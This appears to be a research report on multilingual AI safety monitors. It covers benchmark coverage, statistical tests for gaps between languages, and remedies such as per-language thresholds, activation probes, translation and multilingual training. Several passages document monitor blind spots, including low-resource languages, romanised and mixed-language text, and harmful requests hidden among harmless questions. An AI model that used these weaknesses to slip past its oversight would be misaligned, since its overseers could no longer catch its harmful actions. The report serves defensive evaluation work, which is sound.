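Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Native speakers supplied all the data for eight of them. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mix these methods. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks, so researchers evidently can collect data in these languages.

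Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks don't account for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measure false positives. These counts are approximate. One researcher scored all the benchmarks and a second rescored 12 of them, but the two gave the same score only 51% of the time. They then resolved their disagreements and made the definitions more precise.

The lack of false-positive tests is a serious problem for monitors. Some filters block text that a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. These filters would score very well on a test made up only of attacks, but Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which they blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones.

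In the joint exercise, the Telugu team ran a 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian on their prompts. It flagged 99% of the fraud requests and 96.5% of the data-leak requests as harmful, and the team suggested adding a guard of this kind. But the test probably included no harmless requests, because 96.5% matches 28 of the 29 openly harmful requests about data. Granite Guardian also flagged 61% of the safe prompts in RTP-LX in Bai and colleagues' comparison, so its high recall in Telugu is weak evidence that it can recognise harm in that language.

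A safety score can depend more on the benchmark than on the language. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around local values, but to 1.6% and 3.1% of those in two simpler Chinese benchmarks. In a hate speech competition with four languages, the best system for Bodo, the language with the fewest resources, scored higher than the best system for English (an F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.81). Bodo's annotators also agreed with each other far more often than the English annotators did, so the Bodo test may have been cleaner and easier.

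### How large a gap chance alone can produce

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful cases in every language, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases in each of ten languages. By chance, some languages will have six or seven misses and others 13 or 14. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated this, the gap between the highest and lowest miss rates averaged 9.2 percentage points, even though the monitor worked equally well in every language.

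A short calculation gives the same answer. If every language has the same true error rate *p* and *n* test cases, each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, that is 3 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten measured rates averages about 3.08 standard deviations, or 9.2 percentage points.

The table gives the simulated gaps, in percentage points, for a true error rate of 10% everywhere.

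| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing four times as many cases only halves the gap that chance produces between languages, and adding languages widens it. A benchmark that expands from five languages to twenty will therefore tend to show a larger gap even if the monitor has not changed.

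Resampling the data within each language, the usual way to get a margin of error, doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so the resulting interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations. When the true gap was 10 points, a nominal 95% interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

#### The permutation check

Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the observed gap with the gaps that appear when language makes no difference:

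1. Record whether the monitor was right or wrong on each case.
2. Shuffle these results among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same.
3. Calculate the gap between the best and worst language in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The average gap across the shuffles is the gap expected by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If many cases come from the same template, the researcher has to shuffle whole templates, because a monitor that misses one version will often miss the others.

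The next table applies the check to the five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested on hate speech in eleven languages. Each cell gives the observed gap, then the gap expected by chance, in percentage points.

| System | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 8.5 | 45.7 / 19.7 |
| Classifier | 22.6 / 10.1 | 35.7 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, without Hindi | 9.9 / 11.6 | 34.7 / 21.0 |
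| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.2 / 11.6 | 68.6 / 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 / 12.6 | 39.3 / 12.7 |

The larger guard models did miss more hate in some languages than in others, but the differences in their false alarm rates were no larger than chance would produce. This weakens the earlier finding that PolyGuard in Arabic was the one clear case of a system giving the same speakers more false alarms and less protection. The evidence still shows that it protected Arabic speakers less than speakers of most other languages, but its high false alarm rate in Arabic could be due to chance.

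#### How many cases a test needs

If a monitor's usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a rate of 20%. This is a rough estimate for a test of ten languages, based on the gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates. With 200 cases per language, a gap above about 10 points would occur only 5% of the time if all ten languages had the same true error rate. If one language had a true rate of 20%, the gap would typically be about 13 points, which is usually enough to detect the problem. With 100 cases per language, the 5% threshold rises to about 14 points, and the typical gap would be about the same size, so the test would miss the problem roughly half the time.

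The test needs about 800 cases per language to detect a shortfall of 5 points. This minimum applies separately to harmful cases, harmless cases and each type of harm the researcher wants to compare. The African test by Azime and colleagues has about 1,000 prompts per language, about 500 of them unsafe, so it is large enough to detect a 10-point shortfall in recall but not a 5-point one.

The same arithmetic supports the main result of the joint exercise. Judge C's rate of disagreement varied by 21 points across the nine languages and judge D's by 18. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 or 8 points, or 10 to 11 if the two agents' runs of a task count as one. The differences between languages are therefore probably real, although some may come from the annotators. Comparisons within one kind of task are much weaker, because with 25 tasks per language and a pass rate of 50%, chance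 alone would produce a gap of about 30 points.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw rate of harmful answers mixes several causes. The model may be weak in general or only in one language, the prompts may be hard to refuse, or a few bad translations may distort the result. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates these causes with item response theory, a method that examiners use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is

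P(safe) = σ(α*ᵢ* [(θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θ*ⱼ* is the model's general robustness, and δ*ⱼL* is how much that model gains or loses in the language.
- β*ᵢ* is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ*L* is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts and models.
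- τ*ᵢL* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, for example because of a mistranslation.
- α*ᵢ* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, where γ, δ and τ are all zero by definition, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In another language with γ = 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 3 in that language, it falls to 18%. A raw rate would show only that the model did worse, while the formula lets us attribute most of the fall to this one prompt.

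The data alone can't determine γ and τ, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ by 1 gives the same predictions. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, the method pulls τ towards zero unless the data strongly support a different value. In simulations, choosing anchors this way worked well when prompts were harder in translation about as often as they were easier. It did worse than choosing them at random when half the prompts were harder in translation and none were easier.

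The data come from 16 chat models in five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them smaller or cheaper versions. The researchers ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers.

#### Less safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, less safe than low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failures to understand the prompts explained little of the gap.

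The count of 22 overstates how often English is the least safe language, because several configurations are the same model with different settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe for six of 16 models. But the raw rates show the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the formula. It also appeared on another benchmark, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight of GPT and only eight of Grok. Which models are affected therefore depends partly on the test.

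#### What the prompt-specific term picks up

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few severe mistranslations had very high τ values. Bad translation therefore seems to distort a few prompts greatly rather than all of them slightly. Test builders can use the highest τ values to choose which translations a native speaker should check first.

Conclusions about types of harm are less reliable. Among the 100 highest values of τ, theft had the highest average, 4.0, and the researchers suggest that physical harms transfer poorly between languages. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries are the hot-wiring question in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, below most other categories. The list of the worst prompts also changes considerably when the reference language is not English.

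The formula predicts well for a language missing from its data. When the researchers left out all the data for one language, the formula predicted safe answers with an AUC of 0.875, while averages by language were no better than guessing. For a new family of models, its AUC was 0.834, slightly worse than the 0.863 from a table of average results for each prompt and language.

The study covers chat models' answers, not monitors. To use the method on a monitor, researchers would need harmless cases as well as harmful ones. With only harmful cases, they couldn't tell whether the monitor gives lower scores to everything in a language or can't recognise harm in that language. A new threshold would fix only the first problem.

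### Which findings about monitors hold up

These objections do not explain the largest failures of guard models. WildGuard's F1 was 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil, a gap too large to come from luck or a few bad translations. The guards' many misses in Arabic and romanised Hindi passed the permutation check, and native speakers had written or adapted those cases.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test of agent guards avoids the problem of unreliable judges because the correct verdicts came with the original data. Translation errors would tend to create changes in a guard's verdicts rather than hide them, so such errors could explain part of the smaller guards' instability in Swahili and Amharic, but not the perfect stability of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

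Results that depend on a model judge are harder to interpret. If judges are more lenient in a low-resource language, they will undercount harm there, so a study that still finds more harm in that language has probably understated the gap. A finding of no gap, or of greater safety, is less reliable. For example, Talokar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, two of the three languages in which the joint exercise's judges disagreed most with people. If a model scored those runs, its leniency could explain some of the apparent safety. In Mandarin, judges may instead overcount harm, since both of the joint exercise's judges were stricter than people.

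A model judge can also hide a monitor's mistakes. Suppose a developer uses a model judge to find the harmful runs in Telugu, then counts how many of them the monitor flagged. The count leaves out harmful runs that both models miss, so the monitor's recall looks higher than it is. The error is largest when the two models have similar weaknesses, which is likely if the safety training of both was mainly in English. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to compare a model judge's verdicts with people's, separately in each language, before relying on it.

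## Ways to make monitors hold across languages and wording

If a monitor ranks Swahili requests correctly but scores them all too low, a new threshold will fix it. If it can't separate harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones, it needs a more expensive fix, such as a translator, more training data or a stronger underlying model.

### Setting a threshold for each language

The invented monitor from the start of the report shows which errors a new threshold can fix. At a threshold of 0.5, it made no errors in English but missed both harmful requests in languages B and C. The table shows the results of applying other thresholds to the same scores.

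| Language | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| English | 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

Moving the threshold to 0.3 fixes the monitor in B, but the same change in English would block a harmless request, so it has to apply only to B. No threshold works for C, because the monitor ranks one harmful request below both harmless ones.

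Du and colleagues measured how much labelled data a new threshold needs. For each of their 25 models, they chose a confidence threshold that gave about 95% accuracy in English. In the other 13 languages, the same threshold gave 92.5% on cases held back for testing. Choosing a new threshold with 50 labelled examples per language raised this to 93.7%, 200 examples gave 94.7% and 500 gave 94.9%. Most of the tasks weren't about safety, and a monitor for rare kinds of harm would probably need more examples. Restoring 95% accuracy in the other languages also left more cases undecided. An average of 73% of answers in those languages were above the new thresholds, compared with 85% in English. If a person or a slower model reviews the rest, speakers of those languages will have to wait more often.

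A developer with no harmful examples can still equalise false-alarm rates by collecting ordinary requests in each language and setting that language's threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of them. This takes little labelling, since nearly all ordinary requests are harmless. But it doesn't measure recall. In language C, a threshold of 0.4 would flag none of the harmless requests but miss half the harmful ones.

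The software also has to identify the language before it can choose a threshold, which is hard with short, mixed or romanised text. If it mistakes romanised Hindi for English, it applies a threshold that may be much too high.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier trained on activations, often called a probe, can act as a monitor. If the model represents a request for a bomb recipe in much the same way in English and Swahili, a probe trained on English should work in both.

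Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer where this is most nearly true. They gave Llama 3.3 70B English sentences and their translations, and calculated a score for each layer:

U = (average similarity of a sentence and its translation) − (average similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different sentence)

A layer's score is the average similarity of true translations minus that of mismatched ones, so averages of 0.8 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.3. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest. The researchers then trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using 2,800 English examples and their translations into half of the study's languages. The classifier's average accuracy was 86.2% across 53 languages.

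The classifier's main advantage is speed. It reuses activations the main model already computes, so it ran about 120 times faster than the next-fastest guard. But it needs access to those activations, so developers who use another company's closed model can't add one.

OMNIGUARD averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual tests and PolyGuard 83.2%, but these figures are less impressive than they look. OMNIGUARD's lead came from MultiJail, RTP-LX and a third set of attack prompts. All three contain mostly or only unsafe text, so a guard can score higher on them just by flagging more. On a Ukrainian toxicity test, OMNIGUARD scored 73.1% and PolyGuard 76.1%.

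#### Is the harm signal still there in low-resource languages?

In *Minionese* (2026), Aziz and colleagues distinguish between a model that fails to detect harm in some language and one that detects it but doesn't refuse. A monitor built on activations can fix only the second failure, which they argue is common. Their harmfulness score still separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, and one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were often enough to improve the threshold.

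They also used the score to change the model's behaviour. Software strengthened the harm signal inside the model when their classifier detected harm, and removed it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the models refused harmful requests 54.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 points for two earlier methods.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that Aziz and colleagues made the task too easy by using plainly harmless prompts. Balani and Panda trained probes in English on two small open models and tested them in nine other languages. For the harmless cases, they first used ordinary instructions and then prompts from XSTest, an English set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages.

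| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B: contrast | Aya Expanse 8B: ordinary | Aya Expanse 8B: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

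The probes seemed to work in nearly every language when tested on ordinary instructions, but on contrast cases they performed close to chance in Amharic. A new threshold could therefore make such a probe useful in Hindi or Arabic, but in Amharic the probe would still either miss many harmful requests or block many harmless ones.

Part of this fall may come from translation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model and kept the English labels. A harmless English question about killing a computer process may sound violent in a literal translation. They checked the translations by translating them back into English, but a literal translation would pass that check even if it lost the harmless meaning. The two tests also used different harmful prompts. Still, the AUC on Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu but only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, although the three languages did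 about equally well on the translation check.

Training the probe in more languages may not help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports retraining probes on ten languages, including Swahili, Tamil, Yoruba and Zulu, with 6,000 examples in each. The mean AUC fell by 0.006, and it rose in only one of the four model families. One explanation is that a probe can't recover a distinction that the underlying model doesn't represent.

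### Translating into English first

Translating text into English can get around a monitor's weakness in another language, because the monitor then needs to work only in English. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared classifiers that read comments in the original language with English classifiers that read translations. It covered 17 languages and used only comments that people wrote and labelled.

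The table gives the AUC of the best system of each kind in ten of the languages. "Matched" classifiers were trained on data from the same source as the test data, which is rarely possible in practice.

| Language | Original text, unmatched classifier | Original text, matched classifier | Translation, English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
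| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |

Translation beat the unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and the matched ones in three of seven. But four of the 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little, because even the best system had an AUC below 0.5, so it usually scored harmless comments higher than toxic ones. The same happened in Hindi and Hebrew. Each of the five Indian languages had more than 5,000 comments, so chance can't explain their results, but a problem with the data, such as reversed labels, might. Among the other ten languages, translation beat the unmatched classifiers in nine, by an average of 0.12 AUC in those nine.

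The comparison also somewhat favours translation, because the researchers picked the best system after seeing the test results and had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from than classifiers for the original text. When they used one fixed classifier for both, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation quality, so it helps least where monitors are weakest. This pattern is plausible but rests partly on the suspect data, because the seven languages with the least text include all six with AUCs below 0.5. The seventh is Amharic, where translation by an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave an AUC of 0.99, which is surprisingly high for a small model in the study's rarest language.

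#### When the translator refuses

General language models can translate well, but developers train them to refuse harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. The English classifier then scores the harmless refusal instead of the comment, and lets the comment through. This reduces recall in particular, because refusals are more likely for harmful text.

The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on ordinary translation examples, and refusals fell in every language. The fine-tuned model translated every text in a manually checked sample. Its AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but accuracy fell in some low-resource languages.

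Developers could instead treat a refusal as a flag, but software would have to recognise refusals reliably. In the same check, only 40% of the Arabic outputs that software had marked as refusals were refusals. Dedicated translation software avoids the problem if it translates harmful text as readily as other text.

#### Classifiers and judges on translated text

In six of seven low-resource languages, a small English classifier that read translations was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, whether the judge read the translation or the original. The judge may not understand the original language, but that can't explain why it was also less accurate when it read the same translation as the classifier. The classifier had learned from many labelled comments how people classify them, while the judge had only a prompt. The classifier may also rely on offensive words that remain even in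 a poor translation, while the judge relies more on the meaning of the whole sentence.

This result is weak evidence against model judges in general, because most of the low-resource comparisons probably use the suspect data and the judge is a small model from 2024. Without translation, leading general models did better than specialised guards in the African-language test by Azime and colleagues.

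#### What a poor translator costs

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a monitor that detects the language, translates the text into English and passes it to a 3-billion-parameter model, which generates a short assessment and then a verdict. They tested it on 500 chatbot answers, machine-translated into 132 languages. Its accuracy was 97.2% on the English originals and averaged 70.4% across the 132 languages. The table compares it with Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies the text without translating it.

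| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |

The same English model gives every verdict, so nearly all of the drop in scores outside English must come from translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator was an older model built for 50 languages, which they extended to 132 with limited data. X-Guard did worse in French than in Thai, so a translator can handle a language badly even when plenty of text exists in it. The drop would probably be much smaller with a current translator, but a developer should still test the whole system in each language.

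### Training on more languages

Developers can also translate the data before training, which adds no delay when the monitor is running. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used an English safety dataset from Nvidia to produce 386,661 examples in nine languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai.

They adapted some of the English examples to each culture before translating them. A plain translation of a request for a joke about Jews keeps the same target in every language, while the version adapted for India asks for a joke about Sikhs. The process had four steps:

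1. A language model separated examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. Another model rewrote the cultural examples in English, changing names, festivals, food and places. Four models then judged the new versions, and the researchers kept only those whose majority label matched the original.
3. Google Translate translated everything.
4. Software translated each text back into English and discarded it if an English guard now gave it a different label. A model also checked the quality of the translation.

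The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on this data. The table gives the models' average F1 on eight sets of requests and answers in the nine languages.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (Nvidia's earlier guard) | 64.2 |
| Translated | 81.7 |
| Adapted and translated | 82.8 |
| Plus synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers) | 83.1 |
| Plus stricter quality filtering | 84.2 |
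| PolyGuard, for comparison | 83.1 |

Multilingual data added more than 17 points, while cultural adaptation added about one. Adaptation helped most on requests from PolyGuardPrompts, where it added 4 points, but it slightly lowered scores on two of the eight sets. Adaptation may have helped so little because some rewrites were superficial and the tests contain few local cases. The rewriting was also done in English, so it could add local names but not slang or kinds of harm missing from the original data.

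The gain from stricter filtering may not be a real improvement. Nearly all of it came on RTP-LX and three sets of attack prompts, where most or all of the text is unsafe. Scores for requests fell slightly on the two more balanced tests. A guard that simply flagged more text would show the same pattern, and Joshi and colleagues don't report false-positive rates.

Training on a few varied languages gave most of the benefit. On Joshi and colleagues' own test requests, F1 averaged over 17 languages was 79.1 after training in English and Hindi, and 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese. Training in twelve languages raised it only to 85.3. *CREST* (2025) applies a similar idea to 100 languages, grouping them into clusters and training on 13 well-resourced ones chosen from those clusters. But the 17 languages in Joshi and colleagues' test are all widely written, so their result doesn't show that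 four training languages would be enough for Yoruba or Amharic. For those languages, fine-tuning on local-language prompts, as Azime and colleagues did, may still be necessary.

If most of the non-Latin text in a guard's training data is harmful, the guard can also learn to flag text as harmful because of its script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses multilingual data designed to remove this shortcut.

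#### Choosing the underlying model

More training data can't fully make up for an underlying model that is weak in a language. In Du and colleagues' test, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 were 13.6 to 17.8 percentage points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The other 17 models, nearly all built wholly or partly on Gemma 4, lost 2.9 to 5.7 points.

The researchers then trained the underlying models. After training on 24,000 English examples, Qwen3.8 did 19.6 points worse in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of these with Tamil examples cut the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. Gemma 4 had a gap of about 4 points before any training, and Tamil examples didn't reduce it. A developer who needs a monitor for Tamil would therefore gain more by choosing Gemma 4 than by training Qwen3.8 on thousands of Tamil examples.

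Developers should check such gains on text that people wrote or translated. Du and colleagues compared human translations with a language model's translations of the same test items, and accuracy was higher on the model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, using the model's translation reduced the apparent gap with English from 15.3 points to 6.2.

### Explaining before judging

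A guard can also write a short explanation before its verdict, which may help it interpret an unfamiliar phrase. MrGuard, from Yang and colleagues, writes this explanation in the user's language. The researchers trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, with explanations by GPT-4o-mini. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts on progressively harder examples full of slang and local references.

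The table gives F1 scores on RTP-LX. Aegis 2.0 has the same underlying model and English training data as MrGuard but gives no explanations. GuardReasoner explains its verdicts but was trained only on English.

| Guard | English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Spanish | French, Hindi, Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| GuardReasoner | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 53.5 | 37.2 |

MrGuard lost only 4 points in the languages it hadn't trained on. It's unclear how much the explanations contributed to this, because MrGuard also had multilingual data and reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, its average fell from 89.3 to 84.1, but Yang and colleagues didn't test a version without explanations.

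The scores also give little information about false alarms. Three of the five test sets contain only unsafe prompts. On RTP-LX, the researchers counted a prompt as unsafe if its average toxicity was above 1 on a 1-to-5 scale, so even slightly toxic prompts counted.

The harder training examples also had faults. Volunteers scored how well rewritten prompts kept their safety label and meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. Arabic translations averaged 1.98, but the hardest Arabic rewrites averaged only 1.32, which means many of them had changed in meaning or even in label.

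MrGuard handled mixed-language text well, but it still missed some harmful requests when they were surrounded by harmless Vietnamese questions. The added questions lowered its F1 on XSafety from 93.5 to 81.1, a larger fall than on MultiJail. X-Guard translates each part of a mixed-language text separately. On 100 mixed-language texts, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The test was small, but half the texts were harmless, so false alarms also lowered the accuracy score.

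Explanations take time to write, which matters when an agent makes dozens of tool calls. A quick first check, like the one in auto mode, saves time, but the slower check that follows can't catch harm that the quick one missed, so the quick check must work in every language.

### Letting either of two monitors flag

A developer can run one monitor on the original text and another on its translation, and block the request if either flags it. Suppose the two have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

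- recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)
- false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

The next table uses an invented pair, with recalls of 70% and 80% and false-positive rates of 5% each.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 70% | 5% |
| Translation only | 80% | 5% |
| Either can flag, errors overlap completely | 80% | 5% |
| Either can flag, errors are independent | 94% | 9.75% |
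| Either can flag, errors never overlap | 100% | 10% |
| Both must flag, errors are independent | 56% | 0.25% |

If the two monitors' errors were independent, adding the second would raise recall from 80% to 94% but nearly double the false alarms. If an agent made 10,000 tool calls and ten were harmful, the second monitor would catch one or two more harmful calls and wrongly block about 475 more harmless ones. Even if each monitor had auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would be wrongly interrupted in 33% of tasks with two monitors, compared with 18% with one.

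Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the same guard model reads both versions, it will tend to misjudge the same subjects in each, which reduces both the gain in recall and the number of added false alarms. Translation errors affect only one version, so they overlap less. A developer can measure the overlap by counting the harmful cases that both monitors miss. If both missed 15 in 100 for the pair above, combined recall would be 85%.

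The combination also has to catch more than the better monitor would alone with its threshold lowered to give the same false-positive rate. If that monitor's recall also rises to 94%, the second monitor adds nothing. To keep the combined false-positive rate at 5%, each monitor would need a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, and would catch less on its own. A slower model could also review the flags, but it would wrongly dismiss some of the extra harm the combination catches.

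A monitor could also read several paraphrases of a request, but flagging the request whenever any one of them looked unsafe would multiply false alarms, just as extra paraphrases raise the flip rate. A majority vote would avoid this, but software would have to write the paraphrases without changing the request's meaning. Training a monitor to score paraphrases consistently, as Pinneri and Louizos did, adds no work at run time, although it mainly stabilises "unsafe" verdicts.

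### Using these remedies on agents

The tests of translation, CultureGuard, MrGuard, X-Guard and OMNIGUARD described above all used single comments, requests or answers. Du and colleagues included choosing and calling tools among their tasks but didn't test whole trajectories. The closest results on agents come from remedies that protect the agent itself. Hofman and colleagues found that translation into English helped, and Talokar and colleagues found that a safety instruction did too.

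Translation should add little computation for a step-level guard, because the software needs to translate the user's request only once per task. The translation has to leave file names, addresses and commands unchanged, or the request will no longer match the tool calls. Giving the guard both the original and the translation would let it check details that the translator may have lost. But translation could add errors without fixing any if the guard is already as stable as Gemini 3.8 Flash was in LinguaGuardBench.

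Thresholds are harder to set for agents. A step-level guard's score depends on the tool call and the history as well as the request, so a threshold chosen from translated chat prompts may not work for it. The developer would need examples of safe and unsafe steps, with requests in each language. A test like LinguaGuardBench could supply them, but its 58 requests are not many for choosing a threshold.

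Probes have a similar problem. Balani and Panda read the activations at the end of a short prompt, while an agent's trajectory can be many pages long, mostly in English or code. The harm signal from one Swahili sentence near the start might be much weaker by the end.

Training in English can improve some of the skills agents need in other languages. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on English examples of when to call a tool, its accuracy on that task in Tamil rose from 70.7% to 91.3%, without any Tamil examples of the task. English toxicity examples didn't improve toxicity detection in Tamil, which stayed near 50%. English examples of judging whether a passage answers a question lowered Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. A developer who trains an agent monitor in English therefore needs to test each of its tasks in every language it will serve.
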